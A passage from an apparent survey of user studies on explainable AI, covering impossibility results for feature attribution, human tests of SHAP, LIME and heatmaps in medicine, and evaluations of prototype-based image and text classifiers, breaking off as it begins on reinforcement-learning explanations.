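Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem extends far beyond toy examples. Their theorems cover every method with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for *x* and its average output over the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model.

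SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The theorems do not cover LIME.

Suppose a model's only feature is income, and its output is 0.6 for an applicant who earns $50,000 and 0.2 for a baseline income of $20,000. By completeness, income's score must be +0.4. The score is the same whether the model's output keeps rising above $50,000 or peaks there and falls, so the applicant can't tell from a positive score whether earning more would help.

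Bilodeau and colleagues set up the general case as a statistical test. A user wants to know which of two things the model does near *x*, for example whether its output rises or falls as feature *j* increases. She decides by any rule she likes, but the scores are her only information. *Specificity* is the probability, in the worst case, that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true. *Sensitivity* is the probability, again in the worst case, that she rejects it when the second one is true. The main theorem is

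specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule for judging from the scores whether a model's output rises or falls can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule is sure to recognise rising outputs at least 80% of the time, there are some models with falling outputs that it will recognise no more than 20% of the time. The two guaranteed rates can add up to at most 100%, and a user who ignores the scores and flips a coin already reaches that total.

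The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the baseline data lie outside the range the user is asking about. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near *x* with any behaviour further away, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size meet. The proof keeps a model the same near *x* and changes it elsewhere until the score reaches any chosen value. The AND example illustrates the theorem but isn't strictly a case of it, because it has only 0s and 1s.

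The conclusion doesn't hold if users know that the model is linear, because they can then get the right answer from the scores. The theorem also concerns only guarantees, and a method that fails on contrived models could still work well on the ones people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether someone could have predicted that change from the scores.

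SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, LIME and methods based on the model's slope at *x* sometimes did much better. On images, every method was about as good as guessing, but this result has limited relevance for users because each "feature" was a single pixel. People who look at a heatmap want to know about a tumour or a bird, not whether one pixel should be slightly brighter. The tabular results are closer to the applicant's situation, since one dataset covered credit approval and the question was whether raising or lowering a feature would raise the output.

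### What people read into the scores

No people took part in those experiments. The scores were interpreted using a simple rule, under which a high positive score was a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output. Actual users might be more cautious or make different mistakes.

Professional training doesn't seem to prevent people from misreading explanations. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using two interpretability tools, SHAP and a type of model that shows a separate curve for each feature, and then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much or misused them. Data scientists build models for a living, so there is little reason to expect loan applicants to do better.

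To cover both patients and clinicians, Rago and colleagues tested explanations on 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each participant read about four fictitious patients and saw QCancer's estimate for each, with an explanation from SHAP for two of the patients and from Occlusion-1 for the other two. SHAP scores always appeared as a bar chart, while Occlusion-1 scores appeared as a chart for half the participants and as text for the rest. Every explanation came with a short description of what the percentages meant.

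Participants could usually say which feature had mattered most. Among the public, 72% got this right for at least three of the four patients, as did 86% of the students. The public's figure is slightly inflated because Rago and colleagues excluded five people who got all four wrong.

On the next page, participants had to choose the correct definition of a percentage from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The odds in the published analysis imply that a typical member of the public recognised SHAP's definition about 32% of the time and a typical student about 24% of the time. Neither figure is reliably different from guessing. For Occlusion-1, the figures were 24% for the public and 39% for students, and only the students' result was better than chance. Yet participants' average ratings of their own understanding of the explanations ranged from about 5.5 to 6.8 out of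 10.

The definition test probably underestimated how well participants understood SHAP. The correct option described a "representative importance" across different configurations of the other features, which is hard to understand even for someone who knows the formula. One of the wrong options called the percentage the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature. This is nearly true, since SHAP divides the difference from the baseline into portions, so a participant who chose it may have understood SHAP fairly well. Difficult wording doesn't explain the result for Occlusion-1, because the public recognised its definition no better than SHAP's, even though it is a plain sentence about changing one value.

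A typical reader of a SHAP chart comes away with a ranking. Whether that is useful depends on what the reader does with it. A doctor deciding which symptom to ask about again may need only the ranking. But a patient who concludes that giving up smoking would cut his estimated risk by the percentage in the chart is misreading the SHAP score as an Occlusion-1 score.

### Predicting the output and changing it

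A linear model lets researchers test whether people understand feature-importance scores without the risk that the scores describe the model badly. Its output is a weighted sum of the features, so the weights describe it completely and exactly. If people can't predict a linear model's output from its weights, the cause must be that they have trouble using such numbers.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with about 3,800 people on models that estimated New York apartment prices from either two or eight features. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its estimates. Seeing the weights made people better at predicting the two-feature model's estimates, but people who saw the eight-feature model's weights could not predict its estimates successfully.

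The same experiments tested whether participants could detect the model's errors. The model's estimates were badly wrong for some unusual apartments, and participants could correct for this in their own estimates. People who saw the weights were less able to notice and correct these mistakes than people who saw only the model's estimates. The researchers suspect that the weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment itself.

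Text models have thousands of features, so prediction should be harder still. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, using hotel reviews from the dataset in which "Chicago" was a clue that a review was fake. People identify the fakes only about 60% of the time, so participants had little useful knowledge of their own to rely on. One model was linear, with one weight per word, and classified 87.8% of reviews correctly. The other was BERT, a neural network for text, which classified 89.8% correctly.

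The study took 90 minutes and gave participants far more experience with the model than most experiments do. For each of 20 training reviews, they guessed the model's label and then saw the answer, the model's confidence and, in most groups, highlighted words. They then had up to three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident, without changing what the reviewer had said about the stay. The output and the highlights changed as they typed. After every two training reviews, they labelled and edited a test review without highlights. Over the study, the average participant saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

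The study had 173 participants, about 25 in each group. For BERT, some groups saw highlights from LIME or integrated gradients. Others saw highlights from a "student", a linear model trained to imitate BERT, and one of these groups also got a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label. The last two columns of the table give results for the test reviews.

| Model | Explanation in training | Labels predicted | Drop in confidence (points) | Labels flipped |
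|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear | Its own weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT | Student's weights | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT | Student's weights and word list | 55.7% | **23.6** | **31.6%** |

No explanation clearly improved prediction, even for the linear model. Participants in every group did only a little better than a coin flip. But the experiment can't rule out small gains. For the linear model's weights, the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.1 to +6.7 points. The prediction scores also cover all 30 reviews, including the first few, when participants had seen hardly any explanations, so the average would understate any learning that came late in the session.

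In the editing task, by contrast, the two figures in bold are clearly better than those of the group without explanations. With the student's weights and the word list, participants flipped BERT's label on nearly a third of the test reviews, compared with about an eighth without explanations. Arora and colleagues also claim a significant benefit for the linear model's own weights, but the interval in their regression analysis runs from −0.2 to 6.0 points and so includes zero.

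The popular methods did poorly here. Integrated gradients helped people lower BERT's confidence while the highlights were on the screen, but not after they were removed. LIME didn't help in either phase. Participants did follow LIME's highlights, and about two thirds of their first substitutions were of words in the most strongly highlighted fifth. But editing those words had less effect than editing the words that the other methods highlighted.

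Arora and colleagues' explanation is essentially that people could change the output when they couldn't predict it because they needed only a few words that they knew would push the label in one direction. Predicting the label would have required them to weigh every clue in the review against every other. This explanation also fits the success of the word list, which described the model in general, so participants could apply it to a new review. A highlight covers only one review, so participants have to generalise from it themselves.

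Scores may help users more when the data is a table with a few familiar columns. LIME's 11-point gain on tabular data in Hase and Bansal's experiment is one of the better results for any method, and the result for the two-feature apartment model also suggests this. Neither result suggests that people can combine dozens of scores in their heads.

### Can users tell that a model is faulty?

Explanations might also help people notice when a model relies on a spurious correlation, which doesn't require them to predict anything. A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but has no real connection with the answer. For example, an X-ray model might learn that images with a certain hospital's tag usually show pneumonia. A heatmap could reveal this by highlighting the tag.

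Feature importance can reveal a spurious correlation if the user knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder and more common case where the user doesn't. They trained models on images with added artefacts so that they could verify which models relied on the artefacts, then tested feature importance and two other types of explanation. All three were ineffective when the user didn't know about the artefact, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A blur has no specific location for a heatmap to highlight. Feature importance also produced false alarms for models that didn't rely on an artefact.

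Users may not notice even a visible fault. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judge its cause. For most patients, the participants also saw an AI model's diagnosis, and half of the participants saw a heatmap with it. For some patients, the model was deliberately biased, for example to associate old age with pneumonia.

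Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. The changes from that level, in percentage points, were:

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Most of the 4.4-point gain came from the AI's diagnosis, and the heatmaps added about 1.5 points, though summaries of the study often credit the whole gain to explanations. With the biased model, heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians had lost, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). Heatmaps may therefore have helped somewhat, but even at the top of that range, more than a third of the loss would have remained.

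The heatmaps explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians had the medical knowledge to see that bone density is no reason to diagnose pneumonia. Perhaps the heatmaps did not help because they showed which area the model used, but not which feature of that area. On a chest X-ray the ribs lie across the lungs, so a patch of colour there could mean that the model used the bone or the lung behind it. Clinicians who expected the model to rely on signs of pneumonia could easily have seen the patch as confirmation.

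Jabbour and colleagues used written cases in an online survey. Clinicians at a bedside might check more carefully, or have less time to check. Newer research still gives reason for concern. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care doctors and lay people diagnosed skin lesions with several kinds of AI assistance, including explanations written by a language model. In some situations, adding an explanation did more harm than good.

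### Clinicians and SHAP charts

Clinicians generally like SHAP charts once someone has explained them. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular professionals, participants praised the bars and colours for giving a quick overview. Several found the labels and units unclear at first, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Another approved of the chart because the top feature was a blood marker they would have picked themselves. This match is a reason to trust that the model uses medically sensible features, but it also means that the clinician learned little about the model from the chart.

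*A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, on a tool for patients with the nerve disease ALS, concludes that clinicians may not understand SHAP values well enough without an additional spoken explanation. In *Comparison of SHAP and Clinician Friendly Explanations*, Hur and colleagues (2025) gave 63 doctors an AI system's advice by itself, with a SHAP chart, or with a chart and a written clinical explanation. Doctors moved furthest towards the advice when they had the written explanation. This shift measures reliance, which a well-written explanation could increase for bad advice as easily as for good advice, so it doesn't establish that the doctors understood the system better.

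Much of this research reports what users think of explanations without testing whether they understand them. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP increased their trust in a model that reads heartbeats. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* compares SHAP with two alternatives using the opinions of ten clinicians. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* is unusual because it followed a tool in everyday use. Of 156 nurses, 82 regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their shifts, and those who looked more often were more satisfied, but the researchers state that they never checked whether the nurses interpreted the rankings correctly.

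Studies that measure clinicians' decisions mostly find that the AI's output affects them and that feature importance adds little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses. The AI's suggestion strongly influenced them, but adding simple feature importance did not increase its influence. The influence also did not depend on how useful the doctors said they found the explanation.

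People can understand an explanation without it influencing their decisions. A doctor might understand a chart perfectly and find nothing in it that changes the dose. But in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, the researchers asked participants directly how well they understood where the recommendation had come from, and the explanations made no significant difference to their answers.

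### Which questions the scores can answer

Most users can find the highest-ranked feature in a short list or chart, as Rago and colleagues' participants did. If the scores are faithful, knowing that feature may be enough to catch an obvious data error, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. A list of influential words can also help people steer a model if the list describes the model as a whole. People can use the weights of a linear model with two features to predict its output.

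Users can't tell from SHAP scores what would happen if they changed one feature, unless they also know that the model has no feature interactions and behaves the same way across the range of the change. A feature with a score of zero may still matter, because its effects in different combinations can cancel out. People also have trouble predicting outputs that depend on many features, and they may miss a fault inside the highlighted region unless they already know what kind of fault to look for.

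Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct way to learn what changing a feature would do: decide exactly what the user wants to know, then run the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. This can take many runs when the question covers many possible changes. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's reaction to small changes in a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided that the model's output can't change too abruptly.

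The applicant's question takes much less computation to answer. She wants to know whether paying off half her debt would get her the loan. The bank can run the model once on her application with half the debt, adjusting anything else that would change with it, such as her savings if she uses them to pay it off. It can then tell her the result, without her having to interpret a score.

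## Prototypes: whether people see the similarity the model computes

A bank could explain a loan refusal with an example instead of feature scores. It could show the applicant the record of an earlier borrower who never repaid and tell her that her application resembles it. This helps her only if she can see the resemblance and the resemblance led to the refusal.

Most research on such explanations uses photographs instead of loan records. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, which most later work builds on. It classifies a picture by comparing parts of the picture with parts of those it was trained on. Chen and colleagues liken this to how ornithologists and physicians explain a difficult identification by pointing to typical parts. Researchers usually test such models on CUB, a collection of about 12,000 photographs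 of 200 bird species.

### How ProtoPNet classifies a photograph

ProtoPNet first uses a convolutional neural network, a common kind of network for images, to turn the photograph into a grid of vectors, which are lists of numbers. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a 7 × 7 grid, so each of the 49 vectors stands for a patch of 32 × 32 pixels. A prototype is a vector of the same length. The model for CUB has ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in total.

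The model then takes four steps:

1. Compute the squared distance *d* between every patch vector and every prototype.
2. For each prototype, keep the closest patch and turn its distance into a similarity score.
3. Multiply each score by a weight and add up the weighted scores for each species.
4. Output the species with the highest total.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, give the formula for the similarity score:

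similarity = log[(*d* + 1) / (*d* + ε)]

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score is high when *d* is close to zero and falls towards zero as *d* grows.

Suppose there are only two species, A and B, with one prototype each and a weight of 1. The closest patch in a new photograph lies at a squared distance of 0.1 from A's prototype and 1 from B's. Leaving out ε, the totals are:

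- A: log(1.1 / 0.1) = log 11 ≈ 2.40
- B: log(2 / 1) = log 2 ≈ 0.69

The model outputs A. To get A's probability, it raises *e* to the power of each total and divides A's result by the sum of the results, which gives 11/(11 + 2), or about 85%.

If the squared distances are instead 5 and 10, the totals shrink to log 1.2 ≈ 0.18 and log 1.1 ≈ 0.10. The model still outputs A, even though neither patch is close to its prototype, because the output depends only on which species has the better matches.

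*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, describes three stages of training. The first stage adjusts the network and the prototypes together, so that each picture has a patch near a prototype of its own species and no patch near the prototypes of other species. The second moves each prototype to the exact position of the nearest patch from a training picture, so a developer can show the prototype to a user as a piece of a real photograph. The third sets the weights.

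### What "this looks like that" assumes

A ProtoPNet explanation puts a highlighted patch of the new photograph beside the prototype that it matched. Anyone who claims that users will understand the model from this makes three assumptions:

1. The highlighted patch is the part of the picture that the model used.
2. The user sees the same likeness between the patch and the prototype that the model computed.
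3. Seeing the likeness lets the user predict the output, or judge whether it is right.

A researcher can check the highlight by computation. The other two assumptions are about users, and only a test on people can support them.

### Whether the highlight marks what the model used

The software draws the highlight by enlarging the 7 × 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph. The highlight is less precise than it looks because each vector depends on a much larger area than the patch at its place in the grid, as Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*. A box around a bird's head may mark a vector that also carries information about the branch behind the bird.

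One study compared ProtoPNet's highlights with those of a method that traces the similarity score back through the network to individual pixels. For one prototype of the red-breasted merganser, a duck, ProtoPNet highlighted the back of the head, while the tracing method highlighted the beak. Both pictures are supposed to locate the same match, so at least one is misleading. We can't tell which from this example, because tracing methods can also be wrong.

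The shape of the highlight can also mislead. ProtoPNet draws a rectangle around the area with the highest scores, so if that area winds through the background on both sides of a bird, the rectangle includes the bird too. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) found cases like this and outlined the high-scoring area instead. This removes the rectangle's error, but not the error from enlarging a coarse map.

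Some prototypes seem to match nothing relevant. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on computer-drawn scenes in which each class had its own combination of cubes, spheres and other solids. All the prototypes for one class showed background, yet the model was highly accurate. Perhaps the background vectors also carried information about the solids next to them. If so, a user who took the highlights literally would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the solids.

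### Whether people see the same likeness

The network computes similarity from the distance between two vectors, which people cannot see directly. They can only compare the two patches by eye. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that the two kinds of similarity can differ. They disrupted ProtoPNet's matching with crafted noise, meaning small pixel changes computed to alter a network's response, and also with the distortions caused by saving a picture as a compressed JPEG file. The JPEG result is more worrying for ordinary use, because JPEG files are everywhere, while crafted noise requires someone who wants to fool the model.

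These experiments show that mismatches can happen, but they don't show how often users will meet them. Davoodi and colleagues measured the frequency with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They trained ProtoPNet and several models derived from it on images of birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and similar animals. Workers had to pass a qualification test to take part.

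In one experiment, participants saw only prototypes, two at a time, and chose the one whose highlighted region better identified the subject, or "Both" or "None". A second experiment used the same layout to ask about similarity, but showed two pairs of pictures, each a prototype and the patch it matched. In a third, participants predicted the model's output. The table gives the shares of prototypes participants accepted, pairs they selected as alike, and outputs they predicted correctly.

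| Model | Prototype accepted | Pair seen as alike | Output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |

No model reached 50% for likeness, although these were the prototypes that counted most towards each output. The figures may be somewhat too low, because a participant who found both pairs alike, but one more so, might have chosen only that one instead of "Both". The ratings are also opinions, so there is no chance level to compare them with. Neither limitation easily explains TesNet's results. Participants accepted nearly all its prototypes as clear pictures of something relevant, but saw a likeness in fewer than half of the matches.

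A model can be accurate even when people don't recognise its matches, for the reason given in the worked example. Davoodi and colleagues trained TesNet to tell seven groups of animals apart using one prototype per group. It was right about 88% of the time, although the patches looked very little like the prototypes they matched. To classify a fox correctly, the model only had to place it closer to the fox prototype than to the other six. Nauta (2023), in *PIP-Net*, suspects that the mismatch comes from how these models are trained, which encourages interpretability only at the level of whole classes.

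In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared people's similarity ratings with the models' scores. For ProtoTree, a model described below, the correlation was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations in two experiments were −0.25 and −0.52. Neither differs significantly from zero, and the p-values (.49 and .12) imply that each was calculated from only about ten data points. The ProtoTree result is informative, but the ProtoPNet results rule out little except close agreement.

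People can also see a likeness but be wrong about which feature the model matched. If a prototype shows a hummingbird's red throat, a user will probably assume that the model matched the colour, but it might have matched the texture of the feathers or the edge between the throat and the white breast. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) tries to solve this by calculating how much characteristics such as colour and shape matter to each prototype. Ratings of likeness can't detect this misunderstanding, because a user who has the wrong feature in mind will still say the two patches are alike.

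### Whether people can predict or judge the output

HIVE is a set of tests for explanations of images, and Kim and colleagues used it to run the first experiments with people on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes as a decision tree. At each step it checks whether the photograph contains a certain prototype and chooses a branch accordingly, until it arrives at a species. Each study had 50 participants from Mechanical Turk. Kim and colleagues chose bird species because most people can't identify them, and they removed the names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

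In the main task, participants saw one photograph with ProtoPNet's explanations for four species and chose the species they thought was correct. They were right 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For ProtoTree, participants followed the model's path through the tree and made the last two decisions themselves, which led to one of four species. They were right 33.8% of the time.

The model had classified every photograph in these two studies correctly, so the correct species was also the model's output. The ProtoPNet result is therefore decent evidence that people can partly predict the output from the matches alone, but it doesn't show that they could catch a mistake. Kim and colleagues tested that for Grad-CAM, which draws heatmaps. Participants chose the correct species for 71.2% of the photographs the model classified correctly and 26.4% of those it got wrong, which is about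 the same as guessing.

A second task came closer to testing whether people can spot errors in prototype models. Participants saw one output with its explanation and decided whether to believe it. They believed 73% of ProtoPNet's correct outputs and 54% of its wrong ones. The explanations must have carried some information to produce that gap, but they gave little protection against the model's mistakes, since participants still believed more than half of them. For ProtoTree, participants believed 66% of the correct outputs and 63% of the wrong ones.

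Participants rated their own understanding more favourably. Their average rating across all the methods in HIVE was 3.8, between "fair" and "good". It fell slightly, to 3.5, after they learned their scores, and several wrote that they had expected to do better.

Ma and colleagues thought showing more examples might help. Their method, ProtoConcepts, replaces the single prototype vector with a small region that contains several training patches. The user sees all the patches and can look for what they share. If every patch shows a red throat but the feathers differ in texture, the colour is probably what matters.

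They tested this on Mechanical Turk with ten bird photographs. For each photograph, participants saw explanations for the two species the model rated most likely and chose the species they thought it had predicted. Each method received 49 usable responses, and guessing would be right half the time. Participants were right 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet's explanations, not significantly better than guessing (p = .29), and 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts. The difference between the methods is significant (p = .003).

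This is one of the few cases where changing a prototype method has clearly improved people's demonstrated understanding. The gain is about one more correct answer in ten. The significance test treats only the participants, not the photographs, as a sample, so ten other photographs could give a different result.

The ProtoPNet figures from the two teams are hard to reconcile. People who can pick the right species out of four 54.5% of the time should do better than 51.5% when choosing between two. The teams used different photographs, instructions and layouts for the explanations, and some photographs may have much closer runners-up than others. When results depend this much on the set-up, a single percentage for "how well people understand ProtoPNet" would mean little.

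Davoodi and colleagues' figure of 96% for ProtoPNet seems to contradict both. In their prediction experiment, participants saw the ten highest-scoring prototypes, each labelled with its class number and a confidence, expressed as a percentage of the top prototype's score. If eight of the ten were labelled 14, including those with the highest confidence, a participant could answer "14" without looking at the pictures.

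Participants probably scored so high because of this layout. People from the same pool judged only 40% of ProtoPNet's matches to be alike, so participants can't have needed to recognise the likeness to predict 96% of the outputs. Prediction was much harder in Kim and colleagues' experiment, which hid the numbers. Davoodi and colleagues criticise this choice, with some justification, because the scores and weights are part of how the model decides. But the two experiments measure different things. People can evidently follow the addition at the end of the calculation, but they are much worse at seeing why one species' prototypes received higher scores than another's.

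The 96% also applies only to pictures for which the ten prototypes shown were enough to reproduce the model's output, because Davoodi and colleagues discarded the rest. They don't report a chance level. ProtoPool may have scored low because several classes share each prototype and participants saw three class numbers beside it.

A smaller study shows the same contrast between what people can work out and what they think of the individual prototypes. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues showed 15 people the prototypes for each of ten everyday classes, such as snowmobiles, and asked them to name the class. Participants named 98% correctly for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, compared with 10% expected by guessing. Yet they rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's as fully useful for identifying the class.

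Both results can be true, since one clear picture of a snowmobile is enough to identify the class even if the other nine prototypes show snow. Answers to the naming task can be marked right or wrong, but the task tests whether people recognise what is in the prototypes, and someone can name all ten classes without knowing which new photographs the model will get wrong. None of these studies used counterfactual simulation, the only kind of test in which prototypes seemed to help Hase and Bansal's students.

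### Prototypes made of sentences and generated pictures

Similarity may be easier to see in text. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) presents ProtoryNet, which matches each sentence of a review with the most similar prototype sentence. For restaurant reviews, it needed only 15 prototypes, such as "I love this place" and "Food was terrible", and labelled 96% of reviews correctly. A user can read all 15 in a minute but could not look through 2,000 prototypes showing parts of birds in that time.

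The matches are still not always what a person would choose. In one published example, a customer says that a restaurant is pricey but worth the money. ProtoryNet matches this with a complaint about paying a lot for poor service. Both sentences are about price, but they express opposite opinions.

Hong and colleagues surveyed 111 people, of whom 42 had no technical background, and compared ProtoryNet with ProSeNet, a model that uses longer passages as prototypes. The survey had three parts:

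- *Matching.* Participants picked the best prototype for a sentence from the model's own choice, two random prototypes and "None of the above". This measures whether people see the model's likeness, although random alternatives make it fairly easy.
- *Ease.* Participants rated how easy the choice was. This is a measure of opinion only.
- *Diagnosis.* Participants saw three wrong outputs and pointed out the match that had caused each mistake. This tests the ability to find errors, but Hong and colleagues decided among themselves which match was to blame.

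ProtoryNet did significantly better than ProSeNet at matching, for people with and without technical training. In the diagnosis task, its advantage was not significant for the non-technical group, who are closest to end users. Participants never predicted whether the model would label a review positive or negative.

Users would probably have found the model's label harder to predict than the readable prototypes suggest. After matching the sentences, ProtoryNet passes the sequence of matches to a recurrent neural network, which processes them in order and produces the label. Users can't inspect how it does this. When Hong and colleagues replaced this network with a simple weighted sum of the matched prototypes' sentiment, accuracy on the restaurant reviews fell from 96% to 83%. So a user who adds up all the matches will often arrive at a different label from the model.

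Some recent methods use no stored examples. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) explains an already trained classifier by using an image generator to produce pictures that strongly activate one of the classifier's internal features. These pictures serve as prototypes. The method is meant for fields such as healthcare, where privacy rules may make the training data unavailable.

Most questions in the user study asked for opinions. Participants judged how similar the prototypes were to the picture, whether they could find the prototypes' features in it, and how well the prototypes went together. They also chose the method they thought explained the output best. One task had a correct answer. Participants picked which of two explanations better matched the picture, one made from the classes to which the classifier responded most strongly and the other from random classes. They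 were right 73% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is weak evidence of understanding. If the picture shows a tortoise and the random explanation shows buses, anyone can choose correctly without learning how the classifier works. Borycki and colleagues don't state how many people took part. They list lower scores for two rival methods (57% and 59%), but the figures in their comparison may come from separate studies, since the result they list for ProtoConcepts on birds matches the one Ma and colleagues had already published.

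### Whether a model that is interpretable by design needs a user test

Many researchers call ProtoPNet interpretable by design and would see less need to test it on people. *This looks like what?* lists the reasons: the last step is a simple weighted sum, the output depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data.

In ProtoPNet, the weighted similarity scores are the calculation itself. A developer who adds them up gets the model's output exactly, and setting a prototype's weight to zero removes its influence. Methods such as LIME and SHAP instead explain a model from outside, and their scores can be the same for two models that behave differently. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, citing Cynthia Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's designers, argue that such explanations can be unreliable because they aren't tied to the model's inner workings. ProtoPNet's design loses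 little accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' comparison on birds, it was between 3.5 points less accurate and 2.9 points more accurate than an ordinary network of the same type.

This is a good argument about faithfulness. Prototype models give developers a part they can inspect and change with predictable effects, which LIME and SHAP don't offer. But only the last part of the calculation is simple. The distances that determine the scores come from a neural network as opaque as any other. A user who asks why a patch matched a prototype can learn only that the two vectors were close.

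Explanations also often show users only part of the calculation. Nobody can look through 2,000 prototypes, so explanations usually show the ten with the highest scores. Davoodi and colleagues checked how often a model gives the same output when it uses only those ten. ProtoPNet did so for most outputs, but ProtoPool did so only 12% of the time, and 39% of the time with 100 of its 202 prototypes. An explanation with ten ProtoPool prototypes therefore usually leaves out prototypes that the model needed to reach its output.

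Whether a prototype shows a "meaningful" part depends on who looks at it, so no design can guarantee that it will. ProtoTree presents its explanations as a decision tree, one of the most familiar forms of explanation. Kim and colleagues first tested participants on a simple decision tree, and the participants answered 86.5% of the questions correctly. When the same people judged ProtoTree's outputs, they were right 53.6% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. They understood the tree but couldn't tell whether the pictures at its branches matched the bird. Researchers who present logical formulas as readable explanations similarly assume that people will understand an explanation because of its form.

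People do want explanations of this kind. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to use it instead. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones such as self-driving cars. These margins are large, given that people who saw the explanations in the same experiments believed that more than half of the wrong outputs were correct.

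The best remaining defence of prototypes is that these tests used lay participants instead of experts. Chen, Li and colleagues modelled ProtoPNet on how experts reason, and an experienced birdwatcher may see at once that two patches share a wing bar that lay participants would overlook. Kim and colleagues agree that the ideal test would involve domain experts or the users of an application. But expertise could also mislead people. A radiologist who sees two masses with the same ragged edge has a medical reason to think that the model matched the edge, even if it matched the brightness of the surrounding tissue. She might not be able to say what she thinks the model matched, because, as Ma and colleagues point out, some tissue patterns in mammograms have no name. Researchers could still find out by asking her to predict how the model will respond to new scans that have only one of the two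 features.

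## Explaining a policy by showing what the agent does and values

An agent acts to earn later rewards, so a user can predict one of its actions without understanding the reason for it. Suppose an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man turns left at a junction. It may be going for dots on the left, avoiding a ghost coming from the right, or heading for an energy pill, which briefly turns the ghosts blue so that Ms. Pac-Man can eat them. A user who correctly predicts the turn may have the wrong reason in mind, and then her next few predictions will probably be wrong.

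Knowing the goal isn't enough to predict what the agent will do either. Someone who knows that the agent hunts ghosts may still not know which way it will turn, because that depends on how it weighs one route against another.

### What to ask users about an agent

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) describe four kinds of question whose answers researchers can mark right or wrong. Their example is a small game world in which skeletons attack farmers, soldiers defend the farmers, and the agent controls one soldier.

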